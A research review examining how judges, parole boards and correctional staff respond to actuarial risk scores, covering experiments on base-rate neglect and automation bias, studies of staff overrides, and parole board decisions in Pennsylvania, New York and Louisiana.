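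The most relevant experiment for bail decisions is Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues' *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* (2023). It involved 246 people who work on pretrial cases, including judges, magistrates, prosecutors and pretrial services staff. Each read a paragraph about a man charged with stealing from a pawn shop and recommended detention, release with conditions or release without conditions. The researchers randomly varied the man's race (Black or white), his risk level (low or high), the format of the risk estimate (percentage or frequency) and the outcome it described (success or failure). For example, one participant might read that he had a 10% chance of rearrest, and another that 1 in 10 people like him are rearrested.

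The recommendations did not change with the number format or with whether the report gave the chance of success or of failure. With roughly 120 people reading each format, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and two of the researchers say in Policy Research's *When Pretrial Risk Assessment Results and Release Recommendations Don’t Add Up* (2023) that one study cannot settle the question. They still prefer reports that give the chance of success, as the Calaveras County table does with "55% Likely Arrest Free", partly because this wording carries less stigma.

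The level of risk made a difference only for the white man, for whom people were more likely to recommend conditions when his risk was high. When the man was Black, most people recommended conditions whatever his risk. The researchers suggest racial bias as one explanation. If the same thing happens in court, a low score will help Black defendants less than white ones, even if the score is accurate for both.

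Explaining the uncertainty in a prediction, as Severson and colleagues advise, may not change much either. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers saw either a single probability (30%, 40% or 50%) or a range. According to Rodriguez, who presented the study, the range did not affect how they appraised the risk. Printing a range may still be worthwhile because it is more honest, but a court should not assume that it will make judges more sceptical.

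Graphs have shown a little more promise. In *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication*, a bar graph of the probability had no overall effect on 54 forensic clinicians. But the more experienced staff made better use of the patient's statistical risk when they saw the graph. Without it, their decisions did not respond to that risk. This result comes from part of an already small sample, so it needs repeating.

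### The dispute over artificial problems

Some researchers think the written problems exaggerate the error. In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy. His review found that people almost always give base rates some weight, and that the amount depends on how the task is set up, as in Bar-Hillel's motor problem. He also found that base rates have more influence when people learn them from experience. That may not help judges, because the selective labels problem distorts what they learn this way.

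Gigerenzer (1991) went further in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, arguing that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. If probability describes how often something happens over many cases, as one view holds, a question about one particular cab has no correct answer. He claimed that base-rate neglect and similar errors can be made to disappear if researchers distinguish single cases from frequencies.

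One of Bar-Hillel's earlier problems suggests that asking about frequencies is not enough. She told people that 80% of young adults were married and that the suicide rate was three times as high among single people, then asked how many of 100 young adults who died by suicide would be single. The correct answer is 43, but the median answer was 75. Expressing every fact in the problem as a count might have helped more.

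The objection about single cases also matters less in court than in the laboratory, because a judge may see hundreds of people with the same flag over a career. Whatever a probability means for one of them, most of the group will not be arrested for violence.

A better objection is that real information is rarely divided neatly into base rates and details of the case. According to the commentary *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), the base-rate fallacy may be impossible to define outside experiments that make this division. A past conviction, for example, is a detail about the defendant, but the PSA also uses it to place him in a group with a known arrest rate.

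A person also belongs to many groups, each with its own base rate. The 21-year-old accused of stealing a car is a felony defendant, a young man and someone with a pending charge. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1996) argued that Koehler paid too little attention to the difference between being allowed to use a base rate as the probability in a particular case and being required to. A judge who sets aside the average for all felony defendants may have a good reason, such as knowing the rate for a group more similar to this defendant.

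Another commentary, *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), calls Koehler's critique persuasive but defends laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard for judging the answers. That defence seems right for risk flags, because a judge in New Mexico who thinks the typical flagged defendant will probably be violent is wrong, however one interprets the cab problem.

### From a questionnaire to a hearing

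Judges have much less time to think at a first court appearance than when answering a conference questionnaire. Policy Research describes hearings of one to five minutes, often with the defendant on a video link from jail, in which the judge must also explain the charges and decide whether to appoint a lawyer. The Florida judges had about 15 minutes to answer five questions, and nobody was waiting for a decision. But their answers didn't affect any real defendant, and judges may take more care when someone's liberty is at stake.

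Judges can also resist an intuitive error in work they know well. Guthrie and colleagues gave judges a case in which a police officer smelled what he thought was methamphetamine in a parked car. They asked some judges whether they would issue a warrant to search the boot. They told others that the officer had already searched it without a warrant and found drugs and a murder weapon, and asked whether they would admit the evidence. The discovery should not affect whether the officer had good enough grounds to search, and it made little difference to the judges' decisions. In the first group, 23.9% would have issued the warrant, and 27.7% of the second group would have admitted the evidence.

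The same researchers found strong hindsight bias when they asked judges to predict the result of an appeal. They suggest that judges reasoned more carefully about the search because detailed legal rules govern it and because the question called for a ruling. A bail decision is also a ruling, but much of it rests on a prediction about the defendant, so it is hard to say which result applies better to bail.

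Nobody knows how often such errors change the outcome of real cases. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed the research on judges and found no study that supports a usable estimate. They also warn that researchers tend to look for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

The cab and barrel problems also differ from a hearing because people have to work out the probability themselves. A judge who accepts a calibrated probability avoids the error without doing any arithmetic, but one who raises it from 14% to 50% after reading a disturbing police report may reintroduce the error. Results from these problems don't show which is more common.

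## Experiments in which people are shown a score before they judge

A risk score may keep a judge from making the mistakes people make in the cab and barrel problems, but it also makes automation bias possible. Researchers have documented this bias in aviation, medicine, the military and industrial process control. Experiments with risk scores have mostly found instead that people become a little more accurate when they see a score, but would do better still if they followed it more closely.

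### How automation bias works

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission, a distinction that Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, take from earlier research on automated systems in general. A judge commits an error of commission by following wrong advice despite contrary information, as in the earlier example of a "high risk" label based on another person's convictions. An error of omission happens when nobody notices a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a report has no violence flag, a judge may skip the page that describes the defendant threatening a witness.

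Both errors start when people use the score as a shortcut. Checking a score means reading the file, comparing it with the score and deciding which to believe, while accepting the score takes no effort. People therefore begin to use the machine's output instead of looking for other information, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). If the shortcut causes no visible trouble, they have less reason to check the next time. When the machine is wrong, they either miss the contrary evidence or give it too little weight. In one prescribing experiment that Agudo and colleagues cite, errors rose by 56.9% when a support system wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

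A heavy workload makes it more tempting to accept the score without checking it, since a judge with a few minutes per hearing has little time to check anything. People also rarely check a source they trust. Accountability gives judges a reason to read the file if they must justify every decision, but a reason to agree with the score if they must justify only departures from it. Operators may also feel less responsible if the automation seems to be in charge, an effect known in earlier research as a "moral buffer".

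One experiment suggests that pressure to agree with a computer's advice can sway people more than pressure to be right. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) paid some participants for correct predictions about defendants and others for following the computer's advice. Only the payment for following the advice made people more responsive to it. The evidence is weak because each version had only about 20 participants, but it raises the concern that tracking how often judges override risk scores could push them to agree with the scores.

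### When reliance is reasonable

It can be reasonable to follow a score that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 68% of cases and a person in 60%, and the person has no information that the tool leaves out. That person should normally follow the tool when their predictions differ, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Following a wrong score is automation bias only if other available information should have changed the decision.

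Anchoring means starting from the first number one sees and adjusting too little. A judge can do this even after reading the whole file. Researchers test for it by varying whether people see the score before or after they form their own view.

People may also give good advice too little weight. Green and Chen cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people tolerate an algorithm's errors less than another person's.

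A common measure of reliance is the ratio called influence, or weight of advice:

influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

If someone would have estimated the risk at 20% but says 44% after seeing a score of 60%, their estimate has moved 24 of the 40 points toward the score, so the influence is 0.6. A value of 0 means the person ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. Whether they relied on the score too much also depends on how accurate the tool is and what else they know.

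### People with a score and the score alone

Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 felony defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Courts had released all the defendants, so their outcomes were known. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw a risk score. Its AUC was 0.67, similar to that of real tools.

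Participants earned more for better estimates. Each estimate earned 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the estimate and *o* is 1 if the defendant had the outcome and 0 if not. An estimate of 30% for a defendant who did not have the outcome earned 0.91.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 103 people in the United States to predict whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. Participants first answered yes or no, then saw a computer's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The instructions said that the computer was right in 68% of cases. The table compares the results of the two experiments.

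| Measure | People alone | People with the score | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen: average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Green and Chen: false positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues: correct predictions | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% |

In Green and Chen's experiment, the score's average influence was 0.61, which means people gave it more weight than their own judgement. They would have done better to give it even more, since only 23.7% of those who saw the score earned a higher reward than they would have by following it exactly. The few who said they had followed it completely did best, and the few who said they had ignored it did worst.

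The advice had less effect in the other experiment. Participants changed only 7.6% of their predictions, usually to match the computer. Before seeing the advice, they disagreed with the computer in 28% of cases, and the published figures imply that it was right in about 64% of those. Seeing the advice reduced disagreements by only a fifth. A follow-up in which participants learned the true outcome after every case found no increase in reliance on the advice, although it too had only about 20 people per version.

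The gap between an influence of 0.61 and a 7.6% rate of changed answers may come partly from the form of the question. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, asked 531 online participants for both a percentage and a yes-or-no prediction. Each participant predicted whether police would rearrest 40 people within three years, drawn from a sample of about 3,500 people sentenced by Pennsylvania courts. Participants moved their percentages substantially towards the tool's but rarely switched between yes and no. Even a large change in the percentage, such as from 80% to 60%, can leave the answer at yes.

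The same participants often predicted rearrest even when they put its chance well below 50%. Their average estimate was 50.4%, yet they predicted rearrest for 59.2% of people. The tool predicted it for 29.5%, and 42% were actually rearrested. Because the bonus rewarded correct answers, predicting rearrest at an estimated chance of 40% was a mistake. A judge who detains someone at 40% is not necessarily making a mistake, because the judge may think that a wrong release does more harm than a wrong detention. A judge can therefore accept a low percentage and still make the same decision as before.

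Participants were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. In Green and Chen's study, the more confident people were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the score's accuracy had no detectable relationship to its actual accuracy in their cases. Fogliato and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own accuracy matched their actual accuracy only in the part of the survey that told them the outcomes. Judges rarely get such feedback, and never get it for the people they detain.

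Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants were more confident after seeing that the computer's assessment matched their own. A judge may likewise become more confident and stop examining the case when a tool's score matches their view, even if the two match only because both relied on the same criminal record.

People in these experiments had almost no chance to beat the score, because the profiles they saw contained roughly the same facts that the formula used, with race and sex added in Green and Chen's version. The results therefore show that people use a score inefficiently when they have no extra information, but not that a judge who has heard from two lawyers and the defendant should defer to it.

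### Different responses to Black and white defendants

In Green and Chen's experiment, seeing the score improved predictions about Black and white defendants by similar amounts, but participants were more willing to raise their risk estimates in response to it when the defendant was Black. When the score was higher than the estimate people gave without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for both.

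Participants' departures from the score also differed by the defendant's race. They gave estimates above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. After the researchers accounted for other facts, race had no significant relationship with these departures. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, a past missed court date or a violent charge. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so a reviewer can widen a racial gap without reacting to race. Participants were probably counting those records twice, because the formula had already included them. This is the correlation neglect described earlier.

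Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same unequal response and did not find it. Unlike the tool in the earlier study, theirs included race as a factor, to avoid overstating the risk for white people relative to Black people. They also set a much stricter standard of proof, counting a result only if chance would produce it fewer than 1 time in 1,000. The difference in influence in the earlier study would not have met it, since chance would produce that difference about 20 times in 1,000. The unequal response may be real but small, or it may depend on the tool and the cases.

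### Seeing the score before or after judging

If people anchor on a score, they should do better when they form their own view first. The evidence for this is mixed. Agudo and colleagues report that in Green and Chen (2019), *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the most accurate participants were those who made one prediction before seeing the score and another after.

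Fogliato and colleagues also tested for anchoring and found none. Half of their participants saw the tool's estimate together with the profile, and the other half recorded their own answer before seeing the estimate. The two groups were almost equally accurate. The people who answered first gave final answers closer to the tool's estimate, perhaps because they took the chance to revise as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

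Neither study can separate harmful anchoring from sensible reliance well, because nothing in a profile can prove a risk estimate wrong. Agudo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about guilt. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed clearly to guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third, where its rating contradicted the witnesses.

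One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave a separate verdict. The other group gave their verdict before they saw the rating. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged first gave the right verdict, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

But judging first did not significantly improve final decisions. After seeing the wrong rating, only 43.2% of the people who had judged first gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong rating, but the published figures imply that another 67 chose "medium", an answer that neither the witnesses nor the AI supported. A study that counts only agreement with the AI would miss the people whom wrong advice pushed towards the middle. The equivalent in court might be a judge who doubts a "high risk" label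 and releases the defendant, but adds supervision as a precaution.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, rating guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had seen the AI's wrong rating put guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not seen it yet. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 71 and 80, respectively. As in the first experiment, the order made no significant difference to the judgments people made with the AI's rating in front of them. In those judgments, only about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right.

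The first experiment gives only partial support for having judges always decide before they see a score. When the AI was right, people who saw its answer first did better, with 63.2% judging both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment, so it is uncertain how much delaying good advice reduces accuracy. Risk also differs from guilt, which witness statements can settle, because nothing in a file can establish what a defendant will do next month.

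### Scores and the weight people give to risk

A score can change a decision by making risk seem more important, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. A judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty, job and family, and the law does not say exactly how much risk outweighs them. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether scores change how people weigh risk against other concerns.

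The experiment had 2,140 online participants. About half considered pretrial release and half considered government loans for home improvements. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see a score or not, and to make either predictions or decisions. No participant did both, because asking people to estimate risk would itself make them think about risk. The researchers used the average prediction about each defendant as an estimate of how risky the decision-makers thought that defendant was.

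Each 10-point rise in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 when people saw no score and by 2.39 when they saw one. Showing the score lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant whose perceived risk was 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%.

Overall detention fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%, but it fell more for white defendants, so the observed gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. To find out how much of the change came from people giving risk more weight, the researchers simulated what would have happened if the score had improved only people's predictions. The gap was 5.6 points in that simulation and 7.5 when they included the added weight on risk. The study's headline figure, a 1.9% increase in racial disparity, is the difference in percentage points between these two simulated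 gaps. The added weight lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and by 3.0 for Black defendants, who benefited less because their risk estimates were higher on average.

The effect on loans was larger. The score cut the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more loans, but the rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. At a perceived risk of 30%, an applicant's chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it. It is unclear why the two settings differed. Green and Chen suggest that people already have risk in mind when they think about defendants, but not when they think about home improvements.

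Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not, although their own decisions depended more on risk. If judges react the same way, asking them whether a score has changed their priorities will not reveal much.

Because the analysis uses group averages, the pretrial result has another possible explanation. Seeing a score may make people's private estimates of risk more alike, so their decisions would follow the group average more closely even if they cared no more about risk than before. This would not easily explain the loans result, where people became stricter at every level of perceived risk.

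### Experiments with professionals

*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared 393 online participants with 25 data scientists and 29 people who had studied or worked in fields such as criminology, psychology and social work. The last group included staff who use a risk tool in their country's prison system. Everyone estimated the chance of violent reoffending for 11 cases, based on 23 facts about each prisoner. Most participants then saw a tool's estimate and could revise their own.

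The specialists in criminal justice revised 37% of their estimates after seeing the tool's score, compared with 26% for online participants and 13% for data scientists. Before seeing the tool, both specialist groups already ranked the cases better than the online participants did, with AUCs 0.02 to 0.09 higher. Seeing it raised the specialists' AUCs by a further 0.01 to 0.09, but the groups were so small that most of these gains could be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group of specialists who never saw the tool.

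In discussions, some staff said they "compensate" for a high answer on one of the tool's questions with a lower answer on another, so that the final score matches their own view of the prisoner. None of the experiments could measure this. If an officer does this, a judge or parole board member who treats the score as an independent check on the officer's opinion will count that opinion twice.

Evidence from judges is scarcer. Green and Chen describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one, which could increase inequality. The experiment cannot show whether the assessment changed the judges' estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk.

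### From online participants to courts

Green and Chen argue that lay participants are a reasonable guide to judges, because judges have shown many of the same biases in other experiments. Judges' results on the barrel problem partly support this, since they did only somewhat better than lay people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues see an advantage in using lay people, because judges come from different courts and have different experience with risk tools, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the advice.

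One objection to these experiments is that online participants may make little effort. About 900 of the 1,438 people who started Fogliato and colleagues' survey failed a check on whether they were reading the text. Those who passed spent a median of 10 seconds on each case. Even a bail hearing of a few minutes is much longer than that, and someone's liberty depends on it. Low effort could make people copy the score or skim past it, so it is hard to say which way it distorts the results.

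The task also differs, because participants are usually asked for a prediction rather than a decision like a judge's. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real sentencing decisions and found that they depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of rearrest. A judge who jails a low-risk person for a serious offence may therefore have judged the risk correctly. Lay participants also read a short list of relevant facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges must pick those facts out of police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments, so laboratory results may make human judgement look better than it is. But those documents may also contain facts that would justify overriding the score.

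The exact numbers probably do not apply to judges. The influence of 0.61 was measured in people who read 25 profiles for a few dollars, and a judge who sees the same tool every day for years may come to trust it more or to resent it. Court records show that judges frequently depart from scores, which suggests that their automation bias is not strong. The more general findings are more likely to apply, because they do not depend on the participants being lay people. Anyone will struggle to tell a good score from a bad one without feedback, and may count a criminal record twice when rereading one that the formula already includes.

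The experiments provide the least evidence about errors of omission, because participants had every available fact on one screen and so had nothing more to look for. To test for these errors, researchers would need to give judges a full case file and limited time, and put a fact that contradicts the score on a page they could easily skip.

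## Override records from prisons, probation and parole

Prison, probation and parole staff know far more about the people they assess than participants in online experiments do, because they have a full file and have often interviewed the person. But when researchers compare the risk levels staff chose when they overrode the tool with the original levels, the original levels usually predict reoffending better.

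### How staff change a risk level

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) describes Georgia's parole system, in which a formula gives each parolee a score from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 5 leads to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. The parole officer can then choose a stricter or looser level.

*An Examination of the Professional Override* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) gives examples of when an officer might override a tool's risk level. An officer may raise the level if something the tool does not measure seems to drive a person's offending, or lower it for someone who scores high but is physically incapacitated.

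To test overrides, researchers follow people for several years and calculate the AUC twice, once with the original risk levels and once with the changed ones. Many pairs of people have the same level, and each tie counts as half correct. The selective labels problem is smaller here than in bail research, because the override often affects how closely an officer supervises someone who is already free.

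### Accuracy before and after overrides

*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools for adults and young people. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the AUC was 0.674 before the override and 0.593 after it. The review concludes that staff use overrides frequently and that overrides do not improve prediction.

These figures compare overridden people only with one another, which could exaggerate how much overrides reduce predictive accuracy. If staff moved all of them to the top level, every pair would tie and the AUC would fall to 0.5, even if the top level was right for each of them. A better test also includes the people whose levels stayed the same.

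Orton and colleagues studied the records of 40,539 people in Ontario, Canada, whom staff had assessed with a version of the Level of Service inventory. Staff overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Staff also used overrides at different rates depending on a person's gender, race and current offence. Wormith, one of the researchers, received royalties from a tool in the same family, so he had a financial interest in the score doing well, but studies of other tools have had similar results.

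In Minnesota, committees override the score much more often. Before someone convicted of a sex offence leaves prison, a committee that includes the warden, a police officer and a treatment professional assigns them one of three risk levels, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* summarises a 2018 study by Duwe and Rocque of 650 people released in 2012. The committees overrode the level indicated by the state's own tool, the MnSOST-3, in about half of cases.

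Duwe and Rocque found that the committees' risk levels predicted new sex offences less well than those of the tool, which Duwe helped develop. But only 26 of the 650 people (4%) had a new arrest for a sex offence within four years, and the comparison of levels used only 441 people. If arrests were equally common in that smaller group, the result depends on about 18 people with a new arrest. The researchers suggest several reasons for the committees' poorer predictions, including base-rate neglect and attention to facts unrelated to reoffending.

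### Why upward overrides tend to lower accuracy

Suppose a tool rates 100 people low risk, of whom 10 reoffend, and 100 people high risk, of whom 40 reoffend. With only two levels, the tool's AUC is the average of the share of reoffenders rated high (40 of 50, or 80%) and the share of non-reoffenders rated low (90 of 150, or 60%), which is 0.70. The table shows what happens if staff change the level of 30 people.

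| Change by staff | Reoffenders rated high (of 50) | Non-reoffenders rated high (of 150) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Raise 30 low-rated people, of whom 3 reoffend | 43 | 87 | 0.64 |
| Raise 30 low-rated people, of whom 6 reoffend | 46 | 84 | 0.68 |
| Raise 30 low-rated people, of whom 9 reoffend | 49 | 81 | 0.72 |
| Lower 30 high-rated people, of whom 6 reoffend | 34 | 36 | 0.72 |

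If staff choose the 30 people to raise at random, they will pick about three reoffenders, and the AUC will fall to 0.64. If staff pick six, the people they raise reoffend at twice the usual rate for the low group, but the levels still become less accurate. The AUC rises only if the people they raise reoffend more often than the 25% average for all 200, so staff would have to pick at least eight of the ten reoffenders in the low group.

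Lowering people's risk levels is more promising in this example. If staff lower the levels of 30 high-rated people who reoffend at half the usual rate for that group, the AUC rises to 0.72. Of the tool's 70 mistakes, 60 are high ratings for people who do not reoffend. Only downward overrides can correct those, but Ontario's staff lowered the level of fewer than 1 person in 100.

An agency may accept lower accuracy if it thinks missing a reoffender is much worse than supervising someone unnecessarily. But it could act on that view by lowering the score at which a person counts as high risk. If the score ranks people in the low-risk group reasonably well, lowering the cutoff will catch more reoffenders than moving the same number of people to high risk at random.

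### Whether supervision prevents the offence

If an officer correctly raises someone's risk level and closer supervision then prevents an offence, the researchers' comparison counts the change as a mistake, so effective overrides could look inaccurate. Closer supervision can also make the higher level look right, because an officer who sees someone every week is more likely to discover an offence.

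Assamidanov and Powell studied 8,352 Georgia parolees whose scores were next to a boundary between supervision levels, where an override was most likely to concern a borderline case. Officers chose stricter supervision than the formula recommended for 1,254 people and looser supervision for 941. Within three years, police had rearrested 55% of those given stricter supervision than recommended, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the formula.

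After the researchers adjusted for differences such as criminal history, stricter overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 6.6 percentage points lower. They found no significant difference for looser overrides. They conclude that stricter supervision reduced reoffending, and they think the true effect may be even larger because officers probably chose people who were riskier than their scores suggested.

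The low rearrest rate among people with stricter overrides could have arisen even if supervision did nothing. Officers may have reacted to a violent record and chosen people who were less likely than others to be arrested again. The people they chose had more convictions for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer earlier arrests for felonies, property crime and drugs. The study counted any new arrest, and being older with fewer earlier arrests would usually point to a lower risk of one.

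The study relies on officers being randomly assigned to parolees, but its main estimates compare parolees who had overrides with those who did not, and officers did not choose at random who received an override. Comparing the parolees of strict and lenient officers would have been more convincing. Powell also worked for the agency whose officers made the decisions. The results show that prevention could explain some of the apparent inaccuracy of overrides, but they do not show how much it explains.

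Georgia saved staff time by loosening supervision for 941 people through overrides, with no clear increase in arrests. If closer supervision prevents many arrests, loosening it should lead to more, unless officers are good at choosing people who can manage with less. The lack of a clear increase suggests either that these officers chose well or that the level of supervision matters less than the result for closer supervision implies.

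### Overrides that are not predictions

Some overrides serve purposes other than prediction. An agency may want close supervision for everyone convicted of a serious violent or sexual offence because a single new offence would do great harm or victims expect it. In Georgia, stricter overrides were more common for people with violent offences and for those ordered to stay away from a victim, which fits this explanation. Judging such overrides by whether they predict an arrest for any crime is unfair to the officers.

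Overrides can mislead later readers of a file. A parole board member who sees "high risk" will probably take it as a forecast, even if an officer chose that label to follow a policy. Agencies could avoid this by recording the computed risk and the chosen level of supervision separately. Duwe and Rocque recommend limiting which kinds of cases staff may override and how far they may move the level.

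Staff can also change a result without recording an override. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Virginia officers must give the court written reasons if they override the tool's recommendation. But many of the workers interviewed admitted to influencing the tool's inputs or outputs, sometimes without leaving a record.

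The tool used in Virginia defines employment as at least 20 hours of work a week. One officer there did not care whether the person declared the income, because he thought the employment question was about how people structure their time. Another officer might answer "no" for someone with undeclared income. If prison and probation staff also interpret questions differently, the "original" levels in override studies already include some human judgement, so the studies do not compare a pure formula with a human.

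Riley also found that human decisions can determine whether a defendant gets a score at all. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender said that courts hold a missing score against a defendant if the file notes that the defendant did not cooperate.

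### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

Parole boards decide who is released, so a study of their decisions can test whether a forecast changed who went free. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) studied the random forest system in Pennsylvania that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identified as an exception to the usual simple formulas. The system predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a non-violent crime or not arrested, and rated the reliability of each forecast as low, medium or high.

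The board began to receive forecasts in the second half of 2012, but some were not ready in time for the hearing. Whether a case had a forecast depended mainly on its date, so Berk could compare the two groups almost as if they had been assigned at random. The main exception was that staff gave priority to people imprisoned for violence, who made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. Berk therefore analysed violent and non-violent cases separately.

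Among 14,283 people at their first parole hearing, the board released 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one. Berk considers this difference too small to matter. Before the board could see the forecasts, it already tended to release people with favourable ones, probably because it was using much of the same information. For example, among people with non-violent offences whose forecasts were highly reliable, the board released 70% of those with a hidden forecast of no arrest and 54% of those with a hidden forecast of violence.

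When the board could see the forecasts, those figures were 73% and 39%. The drop from 54% to 39% suggests that a reliable warning of violence may have influenced some decisions. But among people imprisoned for violence, the board released 40% when it couldn't see the warning and 41% when it could, perhaps because board members were already cautious about them.

Berk also used a statistical model of the board's behaviour to estimate how individual decisions would have changed. The model suggested that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of the people it had paroled and paroled 48% of those it had refused. He warns against taking these numbers literally. Together they imply a different decision in about 29% of cases, but the model misclassified about 30% of the board's actual decisions, so its own errors could account for nearly all of the apparent changes.

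Berk compared reoffending among 10,381 people paroled before and after forecasts became routine, allowing for a gradual trend. The odds of a violent arrest compared with no arrest fell by 34%, and the odds of a non-violent arrest fell by 19%. His figures imply that the share of parolees arrested while under supervision fell from about 35% to about 30%.

If the forecasts hardly changed the board's decisions, it is hard to see how they could have caused such a large drop. Berk acknowledges this problem and notes that the analysis of decisions covered only the months when the system was new. Board members may have relied on it more later. The discussions held when it was introduced may also have led them to look more carefully at all their information. Berk knew of no other reform at that time, but says that changes in parole practice could have inflated the result. He helped develop the forecasts,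 so an independent study would be valuable.

### New York's parole board and the risk of reoffending

A parole board can have a risk score and still base its decisions on something else. In 2011, New York's legislature told the state's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, tested how closely the board's decisions followed risk. They used their own model instead of the board's COMPAS scores, and trained it on 91 facts about each of 4,168 men released between 2012 and 2015. The model predicted any arrest within three years with an AUC of 0.79.

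The board released only about 20% of applicants, but the men it released and the men it refused had similar predicted risks. Among those it released, 31% had a new arrest within three years and 6.9% had one for a violent felony. The researchers predict that if the board had released everyone, those figures would have been 35% and 8%.

The model may underestimate the risk of the men the board refused (the selective labels problem), because the board may have seen signs of danger that were not in the model's data. The researchers checked this with 6,784 refused men who later left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7% were. It therefore underestimated their risk, but not by enough to explain the board's decisions. Even if the refused men were twice as risky as the model predicted, the board could have released 49% of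 applicants without increasing the arrest rate.

These results do not prove that board members are bad at predicting, because the law also allows them to consider the seriousness of the crime, and they may fear a public backlash. Only about 1% of the men released after a sentence for second-degree murder had a new violent felony arrest, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. A member who thinks a murderer deserves more time in prison may know that he is unlikely to kill again. Laqueur and Copus cite a review of 168 hearings at which the board refused parole. Most of the applicants had low COMPAS scores.

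The board has since become more lenient, and by 2018 it was releasing more than 40% of applicants. Using the same cautious assumption about risk, the researchers estimate that the board could still have released almost 50% more people without an increase in arrests.

### Louisiana's rule against parole hearings

Louisiana does the opposite by letting a score keep people from reaching the board. A 2024 law requires a low-risk rating from a validated tool before the board can grant parole. According to the Louisiana Legislature's digest, applicants must also meet other conditions, including three years without a major disciplinary offence. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2025 that no other state used scores to automatically exclude large numbers of prisoners.

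The state and Louisiana State University developed the tool, called TIGER, to help prison staff decide which classes or counselling a person needed, not for parole decisions. It mainly uses facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole violations, and does not account for efforts at rehabilitation in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, although some of them would not be eligible for parole anyway.

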